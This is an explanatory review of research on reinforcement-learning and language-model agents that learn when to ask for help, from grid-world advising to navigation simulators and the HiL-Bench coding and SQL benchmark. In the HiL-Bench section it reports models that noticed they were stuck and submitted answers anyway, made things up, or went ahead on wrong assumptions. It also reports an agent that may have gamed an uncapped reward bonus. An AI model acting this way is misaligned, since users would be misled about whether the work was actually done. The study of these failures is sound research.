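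If the advising policies took, for example, 750 iterations to train and saved 50 on each later task, they would make up for their own training after 15 tasks. The transfer result makes this plausible, but the task versions differed only by reflection, and the researchers call the results preliminary. The advised agents could also draw on task policies already trained on a related version, while the agents without advice could not. Some of the gain therefore comes from old task knowledge and not from a reusable skill of asking. To measure how much, researchers could compare them with agents that have the same experienced teammates but ask for advice at random, at the same rate.

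### Earlier and later systems

LeCTR belongs to a line of work that treats advising as its own reinforcement-learning problem, and most of that work trains the helper to decide when to step in. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) describes an early example by Zimmer, Viappiani and Weng (2014), the system whose slow start da Silva, Glatt and Costa had doubts about. At each step, Zimmer's teacher chooses between advising and staying silent based on the student's state and intended action, how much advice it has left, and how many episodes the student has trained for. The episode number is a crude substitute for the student's progress. The teacher receives a transformed version of the student's reward, with a bonus when the student reaches its goal quickly. Zimmer and co-authors designed this reward for Mountain Car, a standard exercise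 with one simulated car, and tested the system only on that task.

Fachantidis and colleagues moved to Pac-Man, where the maze has 1,293 locations and an episode can last 2,000 steps. They wanted a teacher that didn't need to know the student's intended action, since some students, such as a human player, couldn't announce each move in advance. They also pointed out that using a teacher's Q-values to choose advice is flawed, because those values are correct only if the student goes on to play as the teacher would. Early in training, when advice matters most, the student plays very differently.

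In one version of their method, Q-Teaching, the teacher's reward is the gap between its Q-values for the best action and for the action the student intends to take. If the teacher doesn't know the student's intention, the gap is measured from the worst action instead. According to Omidshafiei and colleagues, Q-Teaching performs about as well as Torrey and Taylor's rule, which gives advice when the gap exceeds a threshold, but it has no threshold to tune. The same reward, adapted for LeCTR, gave the poor results in the row labelled "helper's estimate".

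#### Learners with deep networks

Credit assignment is the obstacle to larger tasks. Kim, Liu and colleagues explain in *Learning Hierarchical Teaching Policies for Cooperative Agents* (2019) that one "episode" for an advising policy lasts until the task policies have converged. If the task policies take 500 episodes to converge, the advising policy has to learn over a horizon 500 times as long as a single task episode.

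LeCTR shortens the delay between advice and reward by rewarding each piece of advice right after the learner's next update. This works if the learner updates only on its latest experience, as LeCTR's learners do. They store Q-values in simple tables or coarse grids. But deep networks usually train on random batches of stored experience, so an improvement after an update may come from advice the learner received much earlier, and the reward then goes to the wrong piece of advice.

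Kim and colleagues' method, HMAT, deals with this in three steps. The agents first advise each other for a whole episode. The algorithm then makes temporary copies of their task policies and updates the copies on that episode alone. Finally, the copies act without advice, and their reward during this "self-practice" determines the reward for the advice. The advising policies thus learn directly from unaided performance. The practice takes extra steps in the environment, but the real task policies also train on the experience it produces.

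In HMAT, advice is also a sub-goal that lasts several steps instead of a single move. Kim and colleagues report that the method speeds up learning in large, complex domains where earlier approaches fail. However, the helper decides whether advice is needed by looking at what the learner intends to do, so the learner has no asking policy. Of these systems, only LeCTR trains the learner to ask, and its largest world had 85 squares.

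### Asking without a second learning problem

Many researchers avoid the extra work of training an asking policy by having the agent ask whenever it is uncertain or the situation is new. This works from the first session. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* objects that LeCTR and HMAT need several training sessions under central control. Agents that train together in this way may also become tuned to each other and have difficulty with a new partner.

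The rule that da Silva and colleagues published in 2017 is one of the simplest. If an agent has visited a state n times, it asks with probability

(1 + υ)^(−√n)

where υ sets how fast the probability falls. With their value of 0.5, the agent always asks in a new state, asks 44% of the time after four visits, 13% after 25 and less than 2% after 100. Teammates respond only if they are confident enough themselves.

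They tested the rule in simulated robot soccer, where three attackers learned from scratch to score against an expert goalkeeper. They repeated the experiment 50 times and evaluated the agents without advice. In the better of two versions, the attackers scored significantly more often than attackers without advice from about episode 1,400 to the end of training at episode 5,000. They also used less than 40% of the 1,000 requests each was allowed. Torrey and Taylor's importance rule made the attackers significantly worse between about episodes 100 and 750, because it relied on the Q-values of teammates that had barely begun to learn.

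So two agents can learn a task and help each other without learning when to ask, at least in soccer. The rule did less well in LeCTR's tests, where the simpler version reached final values of 0.57 in Hallway and 0.43 in Room, about the same as no teaching.

#### Novel states and novel advice

Visit counts are useless if an agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice. *Advice Novelty* replaces them with two neural networks. One, G, has random weights that never change, and the other, Ĝ, learns to reproduce its output. The remaining error is small for familiar states and large for new ones:

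n(s) = ‖ Ĝ(s) − G(s) ‖²

The agent asks with probability n(s)/η, capped at 1, where η is a threshold. Earlier methods trained Ĝ on every state the learner trained on, but this one trains it only on states in which the agent received advice, so n(s) measures how new the *advice* would be.

The difference matters if the teacher arrives late. In one test, agents had 100,000 steps to learn to navigate a nine-by-nine grid with pits, and the teacher became available only after 25,000 steps. By then, the agents that asked when uncertain and those that asked in novel states had settled on poor policies. They no longer classed states as uncertain or new, so they didn't benefit from the teacher. The agent with the advice-novelty rule still asked for advice and learned from it.

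Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, who developed the rule, also tested it on five simplified Atari games. They allowed either 50,000 or 250,000 requests in 1.5 million steps and compared each rule with constant asking from the start until the requests ran out. These are the average differences from that baseline:

| Asking rule | Final score, 50,000 requests | Final score, 250,000 | Area, 50,000 | Area, 250,000 |
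|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | −35.0% | −33.0% | −42.4% | −29.9% |
| Ask at random | +5.6% | +15.9% | +13.9% | +37.0% |
| Ask when uncertain | +9.7% | +12.1% | +17.0% | +40.1% |
| Ask in novel states | +17.0% | +10.8% | +22.5% | +26.5% |
| Ask for novel advice | +20.3% | +17.1% | +23.3% | +31.4% |

Every rule beat learning alone, and none required a trained asking policy. Choosing requests well helped when there were few of them, but when there were many, asking at random came within about one percentage point of the best final score and beat both novelty rules on area under the learning curve. This is probably because random requests leave the agent regular chances to follow its own policy, whereas the novelty rules used so much advice that they delayed useful practice.

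#### Setting the threshold

The researchers chose the thresholds separately for each game, using the smaller limit on requests. The best values differed between games by a factor of 25 for uncertainty, 40 for novel states and 50 for novel advice. Trying five values once each takes as much training as five learners, and those runs should be counted in the total training, just as LeCTR's rounds should. The values may also stop working well when conditions change, as they did when the agents could make five times as many requests. Ask-AC avoids this tuning by learning its asking rule.

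In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022) adjust the threshold automatically. Their agent records up to 10,000 recent uncertainty values and asks for advice when the current one is above their 70th percentile. The same setting worked for all five Atari games they tried, so they did not have to tune a threshold for each game. But because the rule is relative, an agent whose uncertainty is low but steady still asks on about 30% of steps until it has no requests left. Sahir and colleagues suggest raising the percentile during training, but someone would then have to design a schedule for it.

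They also tested an agent that reuses advice, an idea from *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent trains a copy of the teacher on the answers it has received. Once its requests run out, it sometimes follows the copy in situations where the copy is confident. Here are the average evaluation scores over the whole of training, from ten runs per agent:

| Game | No advice | Constant advice at the start | Ask when uncertain | Ask when uncertain, then reuse |
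|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 770 | 819 | 820 | 822 |
| Freeway | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| Pong | −7.1 | −3.6 | −4.1 | 2.1 |
| Q*bert | 1,463 | 780 | 874 | 1,200 |
| Seaquest | 2,382 | 3,740 | 3,739 | 4,047 |

Asking when uncertain differed little from asking constantly at the start of training. In Q*bert, both slowed learning badly. Neither agent had to learn when to ask, so the slowdown must come from the advice itself, perhaps because the agents got less practice. Whether advice appears to hurt also depends on the measure. In Q*bert, the agent that reused advice was far behind the unadvised agent for the first two thirds of training but finished ahead, with 3,654 points to 2,679.

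In most of these games, reusing advice made more difference than the timing of requests. Sahir and colleagues compared their agent with an earlier one that also reused advice but asked when its *copy of the teacher* was uncertain. To their surprise, they found no significant difference between the two.

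## Navigation and household simulators: asking added to a trained agent

Simulated homes are much larger than grid worlds, and an agent in them sees camera images or long lists of objects instead of a few squares. Training also takes a lot of computation. One agent needed 2 billion frames just to learn to reach a given point in an unfamiliar home. This favours training the agent on the task first and adding asking later, but the earliest work on asking in these simulators trained the task and asking policies together.

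### Two policies learning side by side

*Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduces a task in Matterport3D, a simulator made from scans of 90 real buildings. The agent receives an instruction such as "Find a towel in the kitchen" and can ask for help a limited number of times. A scripted advisor that knows the shortest route answers each request by describing the next few moves, such as "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left".

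Both policies start with random weights, and the algorithm updates both at every step. The asking policy learns by imitating hand-written rules, under which the agent should ask if, for example, it has strayed too far from the shortest path, is very unsure of its next move or has stayed in one place for several steps. The researchers used rules partly because the best moment to ask depends on the navigation policy, which keeps changing. The rules use the agent's current position and uncertainty, so the training labels they produce change as the agent improves.

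Although the two policies learn at the same time, the asking policy cannot interfere with navigation. During training, the rules decide when the agent asks, and the asking policy only learns to predict those decisions. The researchers also stopped the asking gradient from reaching the navigation network, because letting it through gave worse results in preliminary experiments. They give no figures, but the result is direct evidence that an asking loss can do harm through shared layers.

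Learning to *understand* the answers did slow training. The researchers also trained an agent whose advisor took over the controls instead of giving directions. That agent needed 70,000 training iterations to reach a level of success in familiar homes, while the agent given spoken-style directions needed about 100,000 to reach the same level. In unfamiliar homes, the agent given directions did better, with 34.5% success against 32.2%.

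Nguyen and Daumé (2019), in *Help, Anna!*, came closer to full joint training. Their helpers stand at particular places in the home, and the agent can ask only when it is near one. The helper replies with directions written by a person and a picture of the place they lead to. The two policies are separate networks, and training minimises the sum of their losses over the situations the agent reaches by following both learned policies. The asking policy therefore affects which situations the navigation policy is trained on.

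After each episode, a program labels every step with hindsight. The agent should have asked if it got no closer to its target from then on, or if it was unsure and about to make a wrong move, unless it had already asked in that place. In homes absent from training, success rose from 8.1% without help to 47.5% with an average of 5.8 requests per task. (These are the original figures. Nguyen and Daumé later repeated the evaluation with a more consistent procedure and report that their conclusions still hold.)

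When a perfect navigator followed the directions for the agent, success in new homes reached 83.6% and requests fell to 3.2 per task, so most of the remaining failures came from following directions badly. Both studies report how well agents performed after training, so neither shows whether the navigation policy would have learned faster without an asking policy alongside it.

### A frozen navigator with several questions to choose from

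Two years later, the same line of research switched to staged training. Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2021), in *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, call their system HARI. They first trained a navigation policy on detailed descriptions of rooms and nearby objects. They then froze it and gave it much poorer descriptions, to imitate a robot whose perception gets worse when it leaves the simulator. At each step, the asking policy chooses one of five options:

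- ask for a better description of the current location
- ask for a better description of the goal
- ask for a subgoal, roughly halfway to the goal
- make the move that the frozen policy prefers
- declare the current goal or subgoal reached

The asking policy learns from rewards, using an actor-critic method. Each request or move carries a penalty of 0.01, and stopping carries a penalty equal to the remaining distance to the goal. The asking policy's inputs include the frozen navigator's internal features and its probabilities for each move, so it can learn where the navigator tends to fail. An answer changes only the navigator's input, and the navigator still makes the moves.

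In familiar homes, the success rate rose from 43.4% to 85.8% when the agent started in a new room, and from 16.4% to 78.2% when it had to find a new type of object. In new homes, it rose from 3.0% to 19.8%. About a quarter of the agent's actions were requests for help.

The sevenfold gain still leaves the agent failing four tasks out of five. Some of the improvement in familiar homes comes from restoring information the researchers had removed. An agent that always received the detailed descriptions succeeded 97.8% of the time from new starting rooms, better than the agent that learned to ask, though it made about 12 requests per task instead of 5. In new homes, the same descriptions produced only 9.4% success, so the subgoals mattered more there. With a navigator that carried out every subgoal perfectly, success in new homes was 92.6%, so the frozen task policy, which staged training doesn't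 change, was the main limit.

Learning when to ask was still difficult with the navigator frozen. In a further test, the agent could also request subgoals of subgoals. This raised success in new homes from 21.6% to 33.5%, but lowered it from 86.9% to 83.2% for new starting rooms. An agent that could not request subgoals at all scored 92.2% for new starting rooms. Nguyen and his co-authors found that the critic overestimated the value of requesting subgoals, so the agent requested too many. The navigator never changed, so interference between it and the asking policy can't explain this. An asking policy can learn badly even when the task policy is fixed, which may partly explain slow or poor results from joint training.

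### Ask4Help: an expert takes the controls

Singh, Weihs and colleagues (2022), in *Ask4Help*, started from an existing household agent and left its weights alone. Their asking policy takes the agent's internal memory as input and decides at each step whether the agent or an expert makes the next move. They trained it with this reward:

r = r_fail + 1_ask · r_first + r_step

In object navigation, where the agent has to find an item such as an apple, r_fail is −10 for a failed episode, r_first is −1 for the first request in an episode, and r_step is −0.01 for each move the expert makes. The trained policy used an average of 17 expert moves per episode. Seventeen moves in one episode carry a total penalty of 1.17. Leaving out discounting, calling the expert for that many moves therefore raises the expected reward if it lowers the chance of failure by at least 12 percentage points. A hundred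 expert moves add the same penalty as the first request. Singh and colleagues chose these values because they assumed that once a person has been interrupted, a second answer takes little extra effort.

The right penalties depend on the user, so the researchers trained one policy on thirty versions of the reward, with the failure penalty r_fail ranging from −1 to −30, and gave it the version number as an input. When r_fail is −1, the penalty for the first request equals the penalty for failing, so asking is never worthwhile. At −30, seventeen expert moves are worthwhile if they reduce the chance of failure by 4 percentage points. Users can choose a setting without retraining the policy.

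Singh and colleagues trained the household agent on 75% of the training scenes and the asking policy on the other 25%. An agent usually fails less in rooms it has trained in, so an asking policy trained in the same rooms could underestimate how often help is needed. Learning to ask took 15 million steps, or about seven hours at their reported speed on an eight-GPU server. When they cut the asking policy's training set to six scenes, success fell by only 2 points.

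In object navigation, the success rate rose from 52% to 86% when the expert made 13% of the moves. In room rearrangement, where the agent must put objects back as they appear in a picture, it rose from 7% to 90.4% when the expert made 39% of the moves. The rearrangement agent failed so often that the asking policy could learn too little from a failure penalty alone, so the researchers replaced the penalty with the reward normally used to train agents on that task.

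#### How much is the expert's own work?

The object-navigation expert knows the shortest path to the target, and the rearrangement expert succeeds 92.8% of the time by itself. Much of the gain comes simply from letting such an expert act. Tests with randomly timed help give an idea of how much. Here are the success rates for all four systems, with the first three measured in new homes and the last on rearrangement in new scenes:

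| System | Task policy while the asking policy learned | No help | Random timing | Learned timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2018 | Still learning | 6.4% | 25.1% | 34.5% |
| Nguyen and Daumé | Still learning | 8.1% | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2021 | Frozen | 3.0% | 12.7% | 19.8% |
| Singh and colleagues | Frozen | 6.9% | 77.5% | 90.4% |

The random agents received about as much help as the learned ones, or slightly more. They achieved between 58% and 85% of the total gain, with the highest share in rearrangement. Learned timing added 7 to 13 points in every case, but most of the improvement came from having a helper at all. The systems that trained both policies at once benefited about as much from good timing as those with a frozen navigator, though the tasks are too different for a closer comparison.

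The 13% figure for object navigation also understates the expert's part. In an average episode, the agent made 157 moves and the expert made 17. When Singh and colleagues replaced the trained agent with one that moved at random, the asking policy called the expert for 99% of moves, and the expert made 27 per episode. The trained agent therefore saved the expert about 10 of those 27 moves. The expert's share was low mainly because the agent searched for so long. The comparison is rough because the version with the random agent succeeded less often, at 76%.

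Singh and colleagues also tried fixed schedules, in which the agent acted for 10 to 40 steps, the expert took over for a set number and the episode then ended. Success was 46% to 50% with 20 expert moves and 73% to 82% with 40. The learned policy reached 86% with an average of 17 expert moves, but it could leave the expert out of easy episodes. If it asked for help in only half of all episodes, it would have averaged 34 expert moves in those, close to the 40-move schedules. Much of its skill may therefore lie in recognising which searches will fail.

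The test with the random agent also suggests a difficulty for joint training. An untrained agent performs about as badly as one that moves at random. Its best asking policy therefore hands over nearly every move, which leaves the agent almost no practice. Singh and colleagues report that Chi, Shen and co-authors (2020) had to add rewards to prevent degenerate behaviour when they gave a navigation agent an "ask" action and retrained it.

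### When the frozen agent has not noticed the problem

HARI and Ask4Help both base their decisions partly on the frozen agent's internal state, which works only if that state contains some sign of trouble. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests a case where it may not, using CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test levels it could be anywhere, and the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. The agent had learned a goal that matched the real one only in training, which is called *goal misgeneralization*.

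The researchers froze this agent and gave it a helper, a second agent trained on the test levels. They tried several threshold rules for asking. Five used the agent's uncertainty about its next action, such as a low probability for its preferred move. Two used a standard anomaly detector, which gives a high score to inputs unlike those in training. One of these applied the detector to the raw image, and the other applied it to the agent's internal representation of the image. The thresholds came from the training levels. At the 20th percentile, for instance, the agent asked whenever its confidence fell within the lowest fifth of values seen on those levels.

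Every rule did better than no help, even when the agent asked rarely. But none did better than asking at random at the same help rate, and the five rules based on uncertainty did significantly worse. With those rules, the agent asked mostly after reaching the right-hand wall and seldom when it passed the coin. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so some came early enough for the helper to guide the agent to the coin.

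To find out whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two asking policies directly on the test levels, which a real user could not do. Both did far better than random asking and better than the helper playing alone. The policy that received the raw image asked for help on 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never without it. The policy that received the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% of steps without it. It asked near ledges, where coins often lay and where a bad jump could carry the agent past a coin.

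The researchers conclude that the agent's internal state probably contains no information about the coin. In training, running right always led to the reward, so the network could earn it without representing the coin separately. If so, no threshold on that state can detect that the coin has moved. The experiment shows how far a practical detector of unfamiliar situations can fall short of the perfect one that the theoretical guarantees assume.

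CoinRun also complicates the case for keeping the two policies separate. In the 2018 system, blocking the gradient from the asking policy protected the navigation network. In CoinRun, that gradient might have led the shared layers to keep track of the coin, but only if training had included levels where the coin's position mattered.

### One agent that acts and asks

Some researchers have trained a single agent both to do the task and to ask for help. In *Good Time to Ask*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to find objects in AI2-THOR, a household simulator, and let it ask a teacher whether the target is in view. The teacher's answer marks where the target is in the image. The agent learns to ask through reinforcement learning, and the teacher's answers improved its performance. *ELBA* (2023), whose agent learns both when and what to ask, also reports that asking improves performance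 on navigation and household tasks. As with Ask-AC, an agent could perform better with help even if it learns the task more slowly.

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to language models that take images as well as text. If a model uses the same weights for moves and questions, blocking one gradient, as Nguyen and colleagues did in 2018, would also stop the model from learning to ask.

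### People as helpers

Most of these results depend on a scripted helper that answers every request immediately. Singh and colleagues also tested their object-navigation system with 11 people from their research institute, who saw a map of the home and steered the agent when it asked. Over 131 episodes, the agent succeeded 81.6% of the time with human help, 87.7% with the scripted expert and 55.7% with no help. People often ended the search when the object was in sight but before the agent was within the required metre. In another test, where 80% of the expert's moves were random, the agent still succeeded 61.8% of the time, though the expert's share of moves rose to 20%.

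*Learning When to Ask for Help* (2023) has a similar aim and uses a small help policy that lets a robot call on a person when it is unsure. The best version achieved a 20% increase in a measure of success that also favors short routes, with a human interaction ratio of 21%.

The volunteers in the Ask4Help trial were there to answer requests, but people with their own work to do may not help when asked. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) reports an online study in which 140 paid participants each played an office worker with computers to maintain. A mail robot occasionally asked the player to lead it to a room. Players ignored 45.3% of the 1,260 requests, declined 21.3% and gave accurate help with only 29.3%.

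Nanavati and colleagues fitted a model in which the chance of help is

1 / (1 + e^(−f)), with f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ

Here h is the person's own helpfulness, which is 0 for a typical person, b is how busy the person is, and ρ is the share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked. The model gives these chances for a typical person:

| Time available | Robot asked in one of the last five encounters | Robot asked in all five |
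|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 49% | 49% |
| Just enough to help and finish on time | 24% | 11% |
| Just enough to finish on time | 7% | Under 1% |

Individual differences are just as large. In the case where a typical person helps 24% of the time, someone one standard deviation more helpful helps 78% of the time, and someone one standard deviation less helpful helps 3% of the time. The participants were paid players in a virtual office, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a real office.

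An uncertain answer lowers the value of asking. In the worked example from the theory section, a question cost 0.2 and had a net value of 0.95. If the helper responds with probability q and each request costs the same either way, the net value becomes

V = q[(1 − p) + n(p′ − p)] − c

With q = 0.293, it falls to 0.14. The chance of an answer also depends on earlier requests, so an asking policy needs to take into account how often it has already asked. This is a particular problem for joint training. Kolb and colleagues' learner, for example, initially asked at every step, and a busy person is least likely to help a robot that asks that often. Software agents that rely on people are similarly limited by those people's attention.

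Nanavati and colleagues built their model into a planner that continually estimates each person's helpfulness and accounts for their current workload. They tested it on 100 people against two planners that each used only one of these factors. The robot gained 1 point for each correct room and lost 0.2 for each request. Over 20 encounters, the full planner scored 2.74 on average, and the others scored 1.87 and 1.80. It made 7.8 requests, compared with 9.6 and 10.4, and received slightly more help. A robot that seeks out helpful people could burden some of them unfairly, and the researchers warn that women might end up with more of the work.

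The mail robot learned whom to ask but never learned its way around the building. Some players' comments showed that their willingness to help depended on the robot getting better at its job, and one hoped that helping would "calibrate it". An agent with a frozen task policy can't get better at its task. Singh and colleagues list this as a limitation of Ask4Help, since the agent may repeatedly ask the same person for help in the same situation.

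## Language-model agents trained to ask

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text, including code, a stage called *pretraining*. An agent built on such a model can repair software and query databases before anyone trains it to ask for help. Learning to ask could slow an agent in the grid worlds while it learned the task. A language model has already done most of that learning, so the main risk is that training it to ask will damage its existing skills.

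The two policies are also harder to keep apart, because the model uses the same weights to write questions and code. To freeze the task policy, an engineer has to add a separate component that decides when to ask.

Even a skilled coding agent may need to ask for a fact that only its user knows, such as whether customers can combine two discounts.

### Gaps in real codebases and databases

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI (2026), measures how well agents notice such gaps. The researchers took complete tasks from two existing benchmarks, and human annotators removed or obscured information that the agent needs. In 150 of the tasks the agent has to change a real codebase, and in the other 150 it has to answer a question by writing a query in SQL, the standard database language. The 300 tasks contain 1,131 gaps, usually three to five per task.

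About 42% of the gaps are missing facts. For example, one task is to count "quick pit stops", but "quick" is not defined. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, a region that different users would define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, as when a request for statistics on northern California schools names southern ones.

The agent can ask questions through a tool called ask_human. A second language model compares each question with a list of the information missing from the task. If the question targets an item on the list, the tool returns that information. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". When the researchers checked the second model against human labels, it accepted 91% of the relevant questions.

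They also checked that reference models passed each task at most 5% of the time without the tool, so guessing doesn't work, and that at least one model came close to 90% when given all the missing information. An agent's score with full information therefore measures its task skill, and the drop from that score when it has to ask for the information measures how badly it asks.

Most of the gaps become apparent only once the agent starts working. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the SQL tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description and the tool.

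The researchers score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and *recall* is the share of gaps that it resolves. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything. In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions in a task with five gaps and resolves four of them, so its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The ordinary average would be 44%, but Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

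### How far success falls

Each agent had three attempts at every task, and the researchers counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure known as pass@3. These are the results for four models:

| Model | SQL, full information | SQL, agent must ask | SQL, Ask-F1 | Code, full information | Code, agent must ask | Code, Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
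| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The paper's text gives slightly different best scores when the agent must ask, 38% for SQL and 12% for code.

The large falls in pass rate exaggerate how badly the better models ask. An agent has to resolve every gap to pass, and the average SQL task has four. If an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each gap, independently of the others, it resolves all four in 14% of attempts. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is 36%, close to the 39.3% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved with a recall of 61%. A small improvement in asking can therefore raise the pass rate a lot, which matters for the training experiment below.

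The models failed in different ways. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and mostly went ahead on wrong assumptions. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, but only about a third of them targeted a gap. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues highlight a category of Claude's failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In SQL runs where Claude had no tool for asking, it noted in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway in 45% of 20 such failures. With the tool, the figure was 40%, again out of 20, so the evidence that Claude notices gaps without asking about them is weaker than the 45% figure suggests.

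Results for two later models are mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 27% of all tasks and its predecessor solved 24%, but the difference may be noise, because Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard gives a margin of error of about five points for each score. GPT-5.5 solved 29% of all tasks. It solved 32% of the code tasks, while GPT-5.4 solved 1% of the code tasks. Its recall on code tasks was 55%, about twice that of GPT-5.4.

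OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, the model "asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome", but OpenAI gives no figures for this. Given the jump between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the older scores may no longer describe the best agents.

### Training a model on its questions

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions. They used Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it with LoRA, which adds a small set of weights and trains only those, leaving the original weights unchanged. They trained one version on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 code tasks, and kept 30 tasks of each kind for testing.

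The model learned by reinforcement learning. It earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, and lost 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or repeated one it had already resolved. At the end of the task it also earned the share of gaps it had found, so the total reward was

R = 0.3 · (useful questions) − 0.1 · (other questions) + (gaps found) / (gaps in the task)

In a task with four gaps, each new gap is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. A question then increases the reward on average if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. This encourages the model to ask quite freely, within limits. In the example with 50 questions, the agent would get 1.2 for its four useful questions and 0.8 for the gaps found, and lose 4.6 for the rest, for a total of −2.6, which is worse than the 0 it would get for asking nothing.

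The paper also describes setting the final reward to zero if the agent finds no gaps, to stop the model from learning never to ask. This condition has no effect because the share of gaps found is already zero in that case. Instead, the reward for useful questions gives the model a reason to ask.

The model can earn this bonus only once per gap, so the number of gaps limits how much it can collect. The bonus in *Asking for Knowledge* has no such limit, and an agent in the kitchen game may have learned to collect it without making progress.

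*HiL Bench*, the copy of the paper on Scale's website, has legible labels for the test scores. The figures for training on the other domain are approximate readings from a plot:

| Test | Before training | Trained on the other domain | Trained on the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, Ask-F1 | 18% | about 30% | 46% |
| Code, Ask-F1 | 4% | about 12% | 21% |
| SQL, pass@3 | 11% | – | 24% |
| Code, pass@3 | 1% | – | 7% |

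Precision and recall both improved, so the gain did not come only from asking more often. After training, the model's Ask-F1 on SQL was about as high as that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far more capable model, but Gemini was scored on all 150 SQL tasks and the trained model only on the 30 test tasks.

The gains in solved tasks are less certain than the rise in Ask-F1. With 30 test tasks, a rise from 11% to 24% is about four more tasks solved, and a rise from 1% to 7% is about two. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. Ask-F1 is calculated from more data, since each task contains several gaps and the model may ask several questions.

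Somewhat less than half of the improvement in Ask-F1 carried over to the other domain. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, not just patterns specific to SQL or code. They may be right, but there are simpler explanations for the transfer. Both domains use the same tool and the same judge, which rejects broad questions. Training on either domain could teach a model to ask narrower questions, or to use the tool at all. Either habit could have raised its score on code considerably, because its Ask-F1 there was only 4% before training.

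Every training task was also missing information, so the model may have learned to expect gaps even in complete tasks, which require no questions. The researchers could have tested this by running the trained model on the original, complete tasks and counting its questions.

#### Did the model keep its task skill?

The reward has no term for solving the task. A model that found every gap would get the same reward whether its program solved the problem or was useless. Only the asking policy has an objective, so this is not joint training in the usual sense. Its gradient has no task loss to conflict with, but LoRA's additional weights affect the model's code as well as its questions, and nothing in the reward keeps that code from getting worse.

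The higher pass rate may seem to show that task skill survived. But no task can be passed without the missing information, so the pass rate depends on two things at once:

pass rate = (share of tasks with every gap resolved) × (success on those tasks)

Suppose a model resolves every gap in 15% of tasks and solves 80% of those, so it passes 12% of all tasks. After training, it resolves every gap in 40% of tasks but solves only 60% of those, so it passes 24%. The pass rate has doubled even though the model has lost a quarter of its task skill. Training might also improve task skill, because it gives the model practice at exploring codebases and databases.

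The HiL-Bench experiment can't show whether learning to ask harmed the model's task skill. That would require comparing the model's scores before and after training when it is given all the missing information at the start. HiL-Bench includes this test, and the researchers ran it on the four commercial models, but for the trained model they report only precision, recall, Ask-F1 and the pass rate with the tool.

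An even more direct test would have the trained model ask the questions, then have both it and the original model attempt the task with the answers it obtained. Since both would have the same information, any difference in their results would reflect a change in task skill. To complete the comparison, the trained model would also attempt the task with the answers the original model obtained.

### What instructions can do without training

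Telling a model to ask for help is a much easier alternative to training it to do so. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding products, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. With the standard settings, Codex solved 7% of tasks and Claude Code solved 3%. Both products have tools for asking the user questions, but the agents seldom used them. In some cases, the surrounding software discouraged questions once the agent moved from planning to writing code.

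The researchers then added the ask_human tool and wrote detailed instructions on when and how to ask, without changing the models' weights. Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%.

The two products responded to different wording. Codex improved most when the instructions said it must ask or it would fail the task, which raised its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. The same wording took Claude Code only to 12%. Claude Code improved when the researchers removed a clause that let it skip a question if it believed the answer was in the codebase. Some instructions that helped one product made another worse.

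GPT-5.5 had solved 29% of tasks in the original benchmark's software. The same weights thus produced success rates of 7%, 29% and 53% under different conditions, although the two studies may not have used exactly the same tasks. Much of the ability to ask must therefore already be in the model. Instructions also have an advantage over any kind of training because they can't damage the model's stored skills. They could make an agent ask needless questions when a task has no gaps, but that wouldn't show up on a benchmark in which every task has them.

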